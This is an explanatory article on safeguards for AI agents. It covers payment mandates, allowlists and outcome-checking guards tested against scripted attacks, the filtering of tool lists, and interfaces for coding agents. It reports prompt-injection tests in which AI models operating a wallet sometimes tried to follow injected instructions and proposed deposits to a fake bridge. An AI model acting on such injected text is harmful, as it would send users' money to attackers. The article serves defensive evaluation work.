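Under AP2, the user signs a *mandate*, a digital record of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. The user approves the exact basket if present, or sets limits before going away, such as buying a certain pair of shoes only once the price drops below $100. In the second case, the agent later adds the details of the purchase it finds. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checking between the merchant and the companies that handle the payment.

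| Subject | Limits available in AP2 | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Approved merchants | Merchant and payment companies |
| Amount | Highest and lowest payment, total budget | Payment companies |
| Purpose | Acceptable products and quantities | Merchant |
| Time | Payment dates, frequency, number of payments | Payment companies |

Ordinary software, not a language model, has to perform these checks and run the screen where the user approves the limits. The limit on products is the weakest, because a dishonest merchant could ignore it. The payment companies would still enforce the limits on recipient and amount, and the signed records would help the user dispute the purchase.

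A total budget works only if somebody adds up the earlier payments. AP2 tells agents not to make several purchases under one mandate at the same time, but lets payment companies choose whether to reject them. The documentation could also cause unit errors, because it defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example.

Visa's system is narrower, in effect giving each purchase an allowlist with one merchant on it. The agent requests payment details for a specific merchant and amount. Visa checks that the request matches the user's instruction and that the merchant's charge matches the request. This makes stolen payment details much less useful, but the agent has often chosen the merchant itself. If the user's instruction didn't name a shop, a fake shop that accepted Visa could presumably pass both checks.

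Mastercard has published Verifiable Intent, an open specification designed to work with other payment networks too. Users can set a range of amounts, acceptable items and approved merchants, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. Software can enforce the numerical limits, but the descriptive fields are only informational.

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* includes a sample request for black running shoes in size 10.5, with good ratings, for no more than $150. Software can easily enforce the $150 limit, and it can enforce the size if the user approves particular product codes. But "good ratings" requires the agent's judgment or a trusted source of ratings.

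These systems are still fairly new. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in payments by agents, found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026. It considered the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, the most mature of the systems it examined. AP2's developers have since released version 0.2 and moved work on the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards. The specifications don't measure how many bad payments their rules prevent.

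### A test with 260 scripted scenarios

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, measured this in a simulated cryptocurrency market with both honest and fraudulent exchanges, using a wallet that held about $1.85 million. Each scenario consisted of a legitimate task, the transactions that a possibly misled agent proposed, and any moves by an attacker. There were 14 harmful and 12 benign types of scenario, with ten variations of each. The proposals were scripted, so no agent's skill affected the results.

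A scenario counted as harmful if, with no guard in place, an attacker would have gained more than $1 or taken control of the wallet owner's vault. Ghosh used account balances to measure harm, so the result didn't depend on any guard's rules.

| Guard | Harmful scenarios prevented | Benign scenarios passed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
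| Simulation before signing | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system (Proof-Gated Signing) | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The allowlist prevented a larger share of the losses (about 95%) than of the harmful scenarios, because the scenarios it missed cost about $14,000 each on average, compared with about $116,000 for those it prevented. Both averages depend on the amounts Ghosh chose for the scripts.

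All 40 of the list's misses came from the 50 scenarios in which conditions changed between the check and the transaction, a problem Ghosh calls *state drift*. For example, a price moved, or the owner of a token raised the fee for transferring it. In those 40, the agent was dealing with approved contracts, so the list didn't block the transactions. It stopped the other ten only because the contract that changed wasn't on it. Approval is based on how a recipient behaved when somebody last checked, and an attacker who controls an approved contract can change its behavior without changing its name.

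The 20 false refusals were legitimate trades on exchanges that weren't on the list. A longer list would have allowed them, but someone would first have had to find and check those exchanges.

### Checking outcomes instead of names

The full system asks what a transaction will do to the wallet. It works in four steps:

1. The guard runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records how each balance changes.
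2. A *solver*, a program that searches for violations of a mathematical rule, checks whether the loss stays within the owner's limits if prices are up to 0.5% higher or lower than expected.
3. The guard sets minimum results, such as how much of a currency the wallet must receive. The solver proves that any result meeting these minimums also stays within the owner's limits.
4. The wallet carries out the transaction and checks the results in one indivisible step. If any result is too low, the wallet cancels everything.

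Suppose an agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC for ether at $2,500 per ether, and the trial run returns 3.98 ether. The system accepts up to 1% less than that, so the minimum is 3.94 ether. In the worst case, USDC is worth 0.5% more than expected and ether 0.5% less, so the wallet gives up $10,050 and receives about $9,801, a loss of $249. The loss limit in Ghosh's tests was 3% of the value sent plus $25, which is $326.50 here, so the guard signs. If the price then moves so that only 3.8 ether would arrive, the wallet cancels the exchange and loses only the network fee.

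No attacker gained anything in the 50 scenarios with changing conditions. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, the attacker could read the minimums in advance but found no profitable attack that stayed within them. This result depended partly on trade size and the exchange's fees, so a 1% allowance might leave room for a profit with different trade sizes or fees.

The guard also had to check the recipient's balance, because the wallet's own balance could look normal even when a payment went wrong. In ten scenarios, the wallet sent the intended amount, but fees left the recipient with only 10% to 70% of it. Without the recipient check, the system prevented 86.4% of harmful scenarios instead of 93.6%.

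Each of the system's nine failures was a series of trades at a fraudulent exchange. Each trade lost about 1.8%, which was within the limit. A separate limit of $5,000 per session kept the total below $4,800, compared with up to $10,800 without a guard. The allowlist prevented all these losses because the exchange wasn't on it. Using both guards would have prevented all 140 harmful scenarios, but only 83.3% of benign transactions would have passed.

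The comparison between names and outcomes is less clean than it looks in the table, because the full system also uses lists. The agent can send money to personal accounts only if their owners are approved, and only approved contracts can keep permission to withdraw tokens. These two rules account for 50 of the 131 harmful scenarios the system prevented. A balance can show that $500 left the wallet and arrived somewhere, but not whether it went to the right person.

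Outcome checks also work best when the wallet receives something immediately. A *bridge*, a service that moves funds to another blockchain, takes the money first and delivers it elsewhere later. The system's rule on losses therefore blocks both real and fake bridges, and Ghosh says legitimate ones would need their own list. Ordinary purchases that arrive by mail, such as shoes, present the same problem, so the buyer still depends on knowing the merchant and being able to get a refund.

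The 97.5% pass rate may not hold over longer periods. In five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, 183 of the 200 passed. Nine failed because ordinary trading costs had used up the $5,000 limit, and four because the trades moved the price too much. The other four tried to withdraw more than the wallet held, so refusing them was correct. The checks typically take less than a fifth of a second, but they raised the computing work that the blockchain charges for by a median of 46%. At moderate network prices, that adds about $1 to a transaction, which is trivial for a $10,000 trade but not for a $2 purchase.

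Ghosh designed both the scenarios and the system, and warns that the percentages don't estimate how well the system would work against real attacks. Each harmful type makes up 7% of the harmful scenarios, so the choice of types has a large effect on the results. Ghosh added two types after an audit of the first draft, and the allowlist missed both completely. Without them, it would have prevented 83.3% of the harmful scenarios. The audit also found a flaw in the full system, which Ghosh fixed before the final test. Attacks written by people who hadn't seen the system would be a better test.

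### How well models resist manipulation

Ghosh also tested whether a capable model could catch bad transactions by judgment. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the user's task and the proposed transactions, with known recipients labeled, and had to allow or deny each one. The test used 60 harmful and 60 benign scenarios from the first version of the suite. The results for each type include the allowlist's performance on the same subset.

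| Guard | Harmful scenarios prevented | Benign scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer | 58.3% | 85.0% |
| Model reviewer with simulation results | 58.3% | 98.3% |
| Allowlist | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Full system | 93.3% | 96.7% |

The reviewer flagged risks that the other guards couldn't detect in advance. It objected to every large trade that an attacker was about to exploit because the agent had set no minimum price. But without simulation results, it also refused all five harmless large trades with no minimum price. It approved every deposit to a fake bridge, because the proposed transaction looked identical to a deposit to a real one.

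Simulation results helped the reviewer recognize a fake exchange but made it worse at judging a contract that the attacker changed later. Its approvals of that attack rose from two out of five to all five, because the simulation had run before the change and its clean result gave the reviewer false confidence.

In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, operated the wallet themselves. Each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained an injected instruction. Opus resisted five of the six. Haiku resisted three and reported trying to follow two others, but a safety filter blocked those attempts before they reached the guard. Both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge in the documentation they had read, and the allowlist and the full system each refused it.

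Twenty episodes are too few to estimate a success rate, and the models knew they were working on a test blockchain, which may have made them more careful. The fake bridge case is still informative, because the instruction fitted the task and nothing in the transaction showed that the bridge was fake. Better reasoning about the transaction alone probably wouldn't have helped, but an agent could have searched for independent evidence that the bridge was real.

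### When a list is worth its false refusals

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments and 1% of them are harmful. At the rates in Ghosh's full test, an allowlist blocks about 71 of the 100 harmful payments and 1,650 of the 9,900 benign ones. The list is therefore worthwhile only if the average harmful payment does more damage than blocking about 23 benign ones. If only 0.1% of the proposed payments are harmful, the list blocks about seven harmful payments and 1,665 benign ones, and the threshold rises to about 233.

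| Guard | Break-even if 1% are harmful | Break-even if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 23 false refusals | 233 false refusals |
| Full system | 2.6 false refusals | 27 false refusals |

If a false refusal costs $5 of somebody's time, the allowlist saves money when the average harm costs more than about $116 in the first case or $1,170 in the second. These figures are illustrative, because the shares of harmful proposals are invented and Ghosh chose the benign scenarios to test the guards, not to represent what a typical agent buys.

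The break-even depends heavily on how often the list refuses legitimate payments. For a company whose agent pays the same 20 suppliers every month, the list might refuse only 1% of them. If 1% of proposals are harmful and the prevention rate is unchanged, the break-even falls from 23 false refusals for each harmful payment prevented to 1.4. For a shopping agent that looks for the best price anywhere, it would probably be much higher than 23.

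A more competent agent makes the list less valuable. If better training reduces harmful proposals from 1% to 0.1%, the list still refuses about as many legitimate payments but has a tenth as many harms to prevent. The remaining harms may be ones the list handles well, such as deposits to convincing fakes. But even if it prevented all of them, the list would break even at about 167 false refusals.

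Compared with the model reviewer that saw simulation results, the list would prevent 25 more harms per 10,000 proposals but refuse 1,485 more legitimate payments. These estimates use the 120 scenarios that both faced and again assume that 1% of proposals are harmful. The list is therefore the better choice only if one harm is worse than about 59 false refusals. That threshold is uncertain because the reviewer refused just one benign scenario, and two or three more refusals would lower it noticeably. The list is probably preferable for a company's main account, but the reviewer's judgment may well be preferable for small purchases.

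### Who maintains the list

AP2 and Verifiable Intent let the user choose the approved merchants for each task. This keeps the list short and current, but the user has to know in advance where the agent should shop. A company can have its finance staff manage the list, but they then have to check every new supplier before the agent can pay it.

Adding a recipient can also raise the amount at risk. If each of five recipients has a budget of $1,000, the agent can spend $5,000, and a sixth recipient raises this to $6,000 without anyone approving a higher limit. The payment provider Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a recipient. Replacing one recipient with another counts as adding, since the new recipient starts with an unspent budget. Customers can always remove recipients, because that can only reduce spending.

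Removing a name quickly is harder when many companies keep copies of the list. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards group, criticizes AP2 because taking an agent off a fixed list requires a manual update at every payment processor, and a compromised agent can keep operating until the updates are done. BIAN is promoting an alternative, but the criticism is reasonable for any list copied in many places.

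Payment companies also maintain lists of approved agents, which determine who can offer a shopping agent. To connect directly to Visa's system, a developer has to become an approved participant and register its agent. Visa must approve each move from the test system to certification and then to live payments, and connecting to the test system alone takes about ten business days. A smaller developer can instead use an intermediary that already has access, which saves work but makes the developer dependent on another company.

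PayPal says AP2 currently relies on curated lists of trusted participants, and that the plan is to move towards open internet standards such as proof that a company owns its web domain. Newcomers could then qualify by passing a public test instead of persuading whoever keeps the list. But a fraudulent shop can own a domain too, so proof of identity can't fully replace judging whether a shop is honest.

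A merchant or payment company can also let an unlisted purchase go ahead after the user approves it, which AP2 allows. This delays a legitimate purchase instead of blocking it, so new merchants can still make sales. It works only while approval requests are rare enough for the user to read them. Citigroup's trader dismissed 646 warnings with one click, and a shopper who sees a request every day could easily start approving them without reading.

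Closed lists favor merchants that are already on them. A new shop can offer a lower price and still get no sales from agents that aren't allowed to pay it, and the buyers may never learn about the better offer. AP2's designers warn that if large retailers and payment companies build separate closed systems, the cost of supporting them all would be a significant barrier for small and medium-sized businesses. This is a prediction from people promoting a common standard, and there is little direct evidence yet of how agent payments affect competition. Ghosh's test gives a small example of how a list can exclude an honest business. The allowlist blocked all ten trades at an honest exchange that nobody had added to it, while the system that checked outcomes allowed all ten.

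## How many tools an agent should see

An allowlist blocks a bad action after an agent has proposed it. A designer can also hide tools from the agent, which makes the agent less likely to propose the action. An office assistant with access to e-mail, calendars, files and databases may have hundreds of tools, while a typical request needs only a few. Hiding the rest should prevent some mistakes, as long as the tools the request needs stay visible.

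### How a tool list reaches the model

An agent's software tells the language model about its tools in the prompt, giving each tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does, and the details the model must supply to use it, such as a date. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets them add a whole server of tools at once, so tool lists grow quickly.

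These definitions take up space in the model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, measured in *tokens* (words or parts of words). Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that the definitions from five commonly used servers need about 55,000 tokens. PayPal's definitions added up to 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token window, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026).

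A long list can also cause errors. The model may confuse tools with nearly the same name, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. It may call a tool too early, such as one that sends a message, because the tool is listed before the task needs it. It may also have more trouble finding the right definition in a very long prompt. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that as the list grew, models chose unsuitable tools and wrote malformed calls more often. The share of requests in which they called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

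Even one unnecessary tool can make a model less likely to answer a question. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer without a tool. Adding one unnecessary tool cut the share they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the share answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also made models use the tool less when they needed it.

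### The ToolChoiceConfusion experiment

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) compared six ways of choosing which tools to show an agent. They wrote 102 tasks involving calendars, e-mail and files, and a catalog of 100 tools. Many of the tools were distractors, such as near-duplicates, risky tools that delete or share things, and tools for unrelated work. Four models attempted every task under every method, for 2,448 runs.

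The tools were simulated. If the model chose a tool that suited the task, the software returned a prepared result. Otherwise, it returned an error. At each step, the model received the request, the facts available so far and the visible tools, and had to choose one tool. It had up to six steps to finish the task.

The researchers' own method, *causal minimal tool filtering*, gives each tool a "contract" that lists the facts it requires, *R*, and the facts it produces, *E*. A tool can run when *s*, the set of facts available now, contains all of *R*, and running it adds *E* to *s*. The task is complete when *s* contains the goal. The software looks for the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal, then shows the model only the first tool in it.

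Take the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". The agent starts with a date, a description of the event and a new time, and the goal is the fact "event updated". These are plausible contracts for five calendar tools:

| Tool | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | date, description | event ID |
| `create_event` | date, description, new time | event created |
| `read_event` | event ID | event details |
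| `update_event` | event ID, new time | event updated |
| `delete_event` | event ID | event deleted |

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It checks which tools can run at the start. Only `search_events` and `create_event` can, because the others require an event ID.
2. It adds what each would produce. One branch now contains an event ID and the other contains "event created", but neither contains the goal.
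3. It continues from both branches. With an event ID and a new time, `update_event` can run, and it produces "event updated". The shortest path is therefore `search_events` followed by `update_event`.
4. It shows the model only `search_events`.
5. Once the search has returned an event ID, the algorithm starts again from the new set of facts. One tool can now reach the goal, so the model sees only `update_event`.

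The results, averaged over the four models, were:

| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Wrong tools per task | Visible tools per step | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 1.25 | 100 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 5 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 72% | 1.93 | 10 | 5,039 |
| Every tool that can run now | 65% | 1.98 | 5.73 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest path | 99% | 0.03 | 1.90 | 2,555 |
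| Only the next tool on the path | 99% | 0.01 | 1 | 2,405 |

### Why shorter lists did worse

The keyword filters and the filter for tools that can run now each saved about 80% of the tokens, but agents using them completed fewer tasks than agents given the full list. A keyword filter can leave out a tool the task needs, and then the agent can't finish.

This can't explain the poor result for tools that can run now. The next tool on the shortest path can always run, so it is always on that list. The models evidently chose worse from about six tools than from 100, possibly because the filter hides `update_event` until the agent has an event ID. A model that has to move an appointment then sees `create_event` but no tool for changing an event, and may pick `create_event` as the closest match. With the full list, it can see that `update_event` requires an ID and look for one. Suresh Babu and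 Iyer didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that showing the later tools on the path did almost no harm.

The scoring was also strict. Choosing a tool with no prepared result ended the task, whereas a real agent would often read the error message and try something else. Each task had one intended sequence, so a harmless extra step counted as a wrong tool. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite chose an average of 1.10 wrong tools per task from the full list but still completed every task.

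The benefit of the filter varied greatly between models. With all 100 tools, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks and accounted for about three quarters of all failures. It completed 94% when it saw only the next tool. Nova 2 Pro Preview's completion rate rose from 83% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task with the full list, so the filter mainly reduced its usage, from 24,858 tokens per task to 1,819. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024, and all four models are well behind those of late 2026.

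### Who does the planning

The filter is a change to the environment because it would help any model given the same job. But it also does most of the planning. It receives an exact goal, a complete list of facts about the current state, and correct contracts for every tool. A short program can work out the whole sequence of tool calls from these, leaving the model to fill in details such as the date. The 99% therefore reflects the designer's plan more than a model's ability to choose from a short list.

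In an ordinary assistant, something has to turn "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment" into the goal "event updated". If a language model does this, it may misunderstand the request at this step instead. Somebody also has to write the contracts and update them when a tool changes. That work is probably worthwhile for a company that runs the same few workflows thousands of times a day. Contracts are much less suitable for open-ended work such as research, where nobody can state in advance which fact will complete the task.

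Suresh Babu and Iyer's tests didn't include broken tools or wrong contracts, but the algorithm's response to them is predictable. If the calendar search stops working, no new fact appears, so the shortest path stays the same and the algorithm keeps giving the model the same broken tool until it runs out of steps. With the full list of tools, the model might have found the appointment in a confirmation e-mail.

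A successful search can cause trouble too. Suppose it returns two dentist appointments. The agent now has an event ID, so the filter shows only `update_event`. The agent needs `read_event` to tell the appointments apart, but can't see it and may move the wrong one.

If the contract for `search_events` omits the event ID, the algorithm finds no path and shows no tools, which is easy to notice. It would be more dangerous if the contract for `create_event` wrongly listed "event updated" as a result. The shortest path would then be a single step, so the agent would add a second appointment and leave the old one in place, and the software would record the task as complete.

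### Recovering a missing tool

Suresh Babu and Iyer suggest showing extra tools when a call fails or the filter finds no path. The design of this fallback can matter a great deal. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes a filter that kept only 44% of the needed tools when selecting from a catalog of 2,000. At first, the agent could request more tools without limit, and it completed 40% of tasks using about 370,000 tokens per task. The researchers then let it retry with the full catalog, followed by at most two requests for more tools, and it completed 90% of tasks using about 34,000 tokens per task.

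However, an agent that wrote code to call tools from the full, unfiltered catalog also completed 90% of the tasks and used only about 14,000 tokens. The test had just ten tasks, so small differences in success rate mean little, but the difference in tokens is large.

Designers can also make tools unavailable by accident. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated an agent that stopped calling tools once its developers required answers in a fixed data format. The software enforced the format by setting the probability of any token that would break it to zero. This blocked the text that begins a tool call, so the model couldn't call tools even though their definitions were still in its prompt. Letting the model call tools first and applying the format only to the final answer solved the problem.

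### One tool or five

A filter without perfect contracts risks leaving out the right tool if its list is too short and distracting the model if the list is too long. The chance of a correct choice is the chance that the list contains the right tool, multiplied by the chance that the model then picks it.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde et al., 2026) measured both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 120 requests and 370 tools. A keyword-based program ranked the tools, and the model had to pick one from the top of the ranking. In the adaptive version, a small trained program decided how many of the top-ranked tools to show the model for each request.

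| Length of list | List contains the right tool | Model then picks it | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The model picked the right tool more often from the shorter adaptive lists, but lists of five tools led to more correct choices overall, by only about two requests out of 120.

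The gap between 93.1% and 87.1% probably overstates how much the extra tools distracted the model, because the two figures cover different requests. The longer list included the right tool for some harder requests where the adaptive list left it out. On 23 requests for which the right tool ranked second to fifth, the model chose correctly 60.9% of the time with five tools. With the adaptive list, the overall figure was about 48%, because the right tool was often missing.

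Repantis and colleagues recommend scoring a list of tools by how much more likely it is than a random list to contain the right tool. A random list of *k* tools out of *N* contains the one right tool with probability *k*/*N*. If the actual list contains it with probability *p*, the score is log₂(*pN*/*k*). For 370 tools, a list of one scores log₂(0.650 × 370), or 7.9, and a list of five scores log₂(0.842 × 370 / 5), or 6.0. The list of one scores higher even though it led to the fewest correct choices. The score is useful for comparing rankings, but a designer who wants agents to complete tasks should measure task completion directly.

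The best number of tools to show also depends on how well they are ranked. In another test with 100 candidates, a keyword ranking put the right tool first only 33% of the time, and the trained program showed 81 tools on average. With a ranking based on meaning, the right tool came first 60% of the time, and the program showed about two.

### Tighter instructions and fewer design options

A designer can make the instructions more specific instead of shortening the tool list. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, tested a GPT-4o agent on 12 office tasks, each described once briefly and once in detail. The detailed descriptions named the files to use, the steps to follow and the exact form of the result. With them, the agent passed 34 of 49 checkpoints, up from 24, and completed four tasks instead of two. The average cost per task fell slightly.

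Much of the gain came from telling the agent where to find its data. In one task, it never opened the three files it needed until the instructions gave their locations, and its score then rose from 20% to 100%. As with the contracts in ToolChoiceConfusion, the designer had done part of the agent's work in advance. Tasks that also involved messages, calendars or several systems stayed at about 35%, because better instructions couldn't fix failed logins and unsent messages.

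*Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that designs a team of AI agents for each question by choosing the agents' roles, instructions and tools. On 500 questions that required combining facts from several passages, the teams answered 69.4% correctly. Accuracy fell to 67.9% when the software could only assign tools to a single agent, and to 60.3% when it could only add instructions.

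This doesn't contradict ToolChoiceConfusion, where the best filters removed tools that the task didn't need. Sagar and colleagues removed options that had helped the software that designs the agents. They also didn't retrain that software for the smaller set, which may account for part of the loss.

The value of extra tools depended on the task. In training runs, teams with every tool completed 87.3% of spreadsheet tasks, while teams with none completed 44.8%. On school arithmetic, both groups got about 98% right, but the teams with every tool used 17 times as many tokens. The software selected which teams to try, so this is not a controlled comparison.

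### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still sometimes do worse with long tool lists. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna on 100 tasks with about 15 tools each, then added random tools. The model received the tools either as a flat list or as a tree of categories, where it opened only the branches that looked relevant. A task counted as passed if the answer met at least 75% of the requirements.

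| Average number of tools | Passed with a flat list | Passed with a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 61% | 70% |
| 45 | 64% | 64% |
| 65 | 54% | 66% |

The flat list did slightly better with 45 tools than with 15, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the drop at 65 tools is larger. The tree is also more flexible than a fixed shortlist, because the model narrows the choices itself and nobody has to specify the goal in advance.

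Anthropic's tool search works similarly. The model starts with a search tool and a few common tools, and loads three to five others when it needs them. Anthropic says that Claude's accuracy falls significantly when it has more than 30 to 50 tools. Wu (2025), in *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74% with tool search. Each search takes extra time, so loading every tool is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten, according to Anthropic's documentation for agent developers.

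Other tests found less benefit from showing agents fewer tools. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on finding software faults with access to system logs, team chat and project plans. Removing the chat and planning tools did not significantly change accuracy, but removing the log tools clearly lowered it. In *GatewayBench* (2026), raising the number of irrelevant tools from 158 to 358 had little effect on GPT-5.1 in two of three set-ups.

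In *TRACER* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the right tool 4.7 percentage points more often when it was given five tools instead of all 128. On a banking benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 both did better with the full list than with any of the shortlists. Long tool lists seem to hurt small models more. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 68% with 15 tools to 51% with 120, and rose back to 60% with a selection of 43.

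Labeling tools can reduce risky choices without hiding any tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) added each tool's level of access and cost to its description. Qwen3.5-397B then chose needlessly powerful tools about half as often, a drop of 19 percentage points. The rate for GPT-5.2, which was already low, fell by 3 points. Such labels are informational jigs in Kirsh's sense, so they leave the powerful tool available for the occasional task that needs it.

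A designer can also replace many specialized tools with a few general ones. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on investigations of natural disasters. Its software contains 170 reusable operations for particular kinds of data, but it gave the agents six general tools, including ones for searching files and running Python code. These six could express every workflow in the benchmark, so in principle the simplification did not reduce coverage.

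## Coding agents: a special interface or a plain command line

Some coding agents have only one general tool, the *command line*, where a programmer types commands for the computer to run. On most Linux systems, a program called Bash interprets these commands. With Bash, an agent can search, edit and delete files, run tests and start any other installed program. In 2024 researchers got better results by building a special interface on top of the command line, but by 2026 the same team was recommending an agent that had only Bash.

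### SWE-agent in 2024

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, found that models of the time used the command line badly. Many Bash commands have dozens of options, a search can return pages of irrelevant lines, and a successful edit often produces no output, so the model can't see what it has changed. The researchers left the model alone and built an interface with four main parts:

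- Search: three commands look for file names or for text in files. They list at most 50 results. If there are more, the agent gets no list, only a suggestion to search for something more specific.
- Viewing: a file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time and gives the number of lines above and below them.
- Editing: one command replaces a range of lines, such as 404 to 407, and the viewer then shows the result. A *linter*, a program that looks for errors such as a missing bracket, checks each edit. If it finds a serious error, the software discards the edit and asks the agent to try again.
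- History: the software shortens all but the last five results to one line each, which keeps outdated copies of files out of the prompt.

Ordinary Linux commands still worked, so the interface didn't shrink the agent's action space. Most of the interface resembled the tray in Kirsh's example, a tool that does more in one step. Only the linter blocked anything, and an agent could presumably still break a file with an ordinary command.

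The researchers tested the interface on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. An agent solves a problem if the project's tests pass after its changes. On a sample of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 10.7 percentage points more with SWE-agent than with an ordinary command line, but only the SWE-agent version had a worked example. The gap is 7 points when both versions have one and 9 when neither does.

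| Interface | Solved with a worked example | Solved without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command line | 11.0% | 7.3% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 16.3% |

Yang and colleagues also changed one part at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
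| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |
| Full history | 15.0% |

A difference of three points is only nine tasks, so some of the smaller effects may be chance. The most surprising result is that showing one search match at a time, as in a text editor, did worse than having no special search at all. The model often went through every match, where a person would stop after a few, and this could use up its budget.

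The agent still made many errors with the special interface. The linter rejected at least one edit in just over half of the runs on the full benchmark. The model eventually got an edit right 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, so one bad edit often led to more. In about half of the unsolved tasks in the sample, the agent's code didn't fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly, which a better editor can't do much to prevent.

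### A hundred lines of code

The same team later built a much simpler agent, *mini-swe-agent* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026). Its core is about 100 lines of Python that run the usual agent loop, with Bash commands as the only actions. It has no special search tool, viewer, editor or linter, and it never shortens the history.

This agent solved over 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. Lieret and Jimenez emphasized tools and interfaces in 2024, but they write that "a lot of this is not needed at all" now that models are more capable. They recommend the small agent as the default and SWE-agent mainly for people who want to experiment with different tools.

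The 18% and the 74% are not directly comparable, because both the model and the tasks changed. According to SWE-bench, people checked that each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had a clear description, correct tests and enough information. The 2024 sample had no such check, so it may include tasks that no agent could reasonably solve.

The old interface can't explain the rise in scores, since the new agent doesn't have it. Better models probably account for most of the rise, and fairer tasks for some of it. The scores don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have done even better with SWE-agent's tools. Testing that would require running both agents with the same model on the same tasks.

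*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) calls interfaces like SWE-agent's "transitional mechanisms" and proposes redesigning software so that machines can use it directly. SWE-agent's interface does seem to have been transitional, but because models became good enough to use the existing command line, not because the command line was redesigned.

Small details of the surrounding software may still affect a model's score. SWE-bench compares models by running them all with mini-SWE-agent, but warns that results from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable. Version 1 extracted the command from the model's text, while version 2 receives it as a tool call.

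### Vercel's data agent

Two tests that each kept the model fixed, and asked about data instead of programming, support different conclusions. One comes from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells tools for building AI agents. Its employees use an internal agent, d0, which answers their questions by writing SQL database queries. The original d0 had 17 specialized tools for jobs such as searching the database's structure, planning a query and checking its syntax.

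Qu describes in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* how Vercel replaced its agent's earlier tools with two, one that runs Bash commands and one that runs SQL queries. The agent now uses ordinary search commands to read the files that describe the company's data. The old and new versions both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | 17 tools | 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
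| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

The test had only five queries, so the improvement from 80% to 100% is one extra success. The averages may also be unreliable. Qu reports an average of about 12 steps with the old tools, but one query took 100 steps, which alone would bring the average over five queries to at least 20. Vercel also sells the sandbox that the new version runs in, so it has an interest in the result.

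Still, Qu's explanation is plausible. The old tools selected and summarized information that the model could have read in the original files, and Vercel had to readjust the tools whenever it changed the model. Qu adds that the new design depends on clear, consistent documentation, without which an agent with access to the files would just write wrong queries faster.

### When direct queries won

Vercel then invited Ankur Goyal of Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI applications, to check whether Bash is all an agent needs. Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* reports the results. Goyal's team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 questions about a collection of bug reports and proposed code changes, such as how many open reports mention "security". One version of the agent could query a database, another could use Bash on files containing the same data, and a third could only search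 and read those files.

| Tools | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
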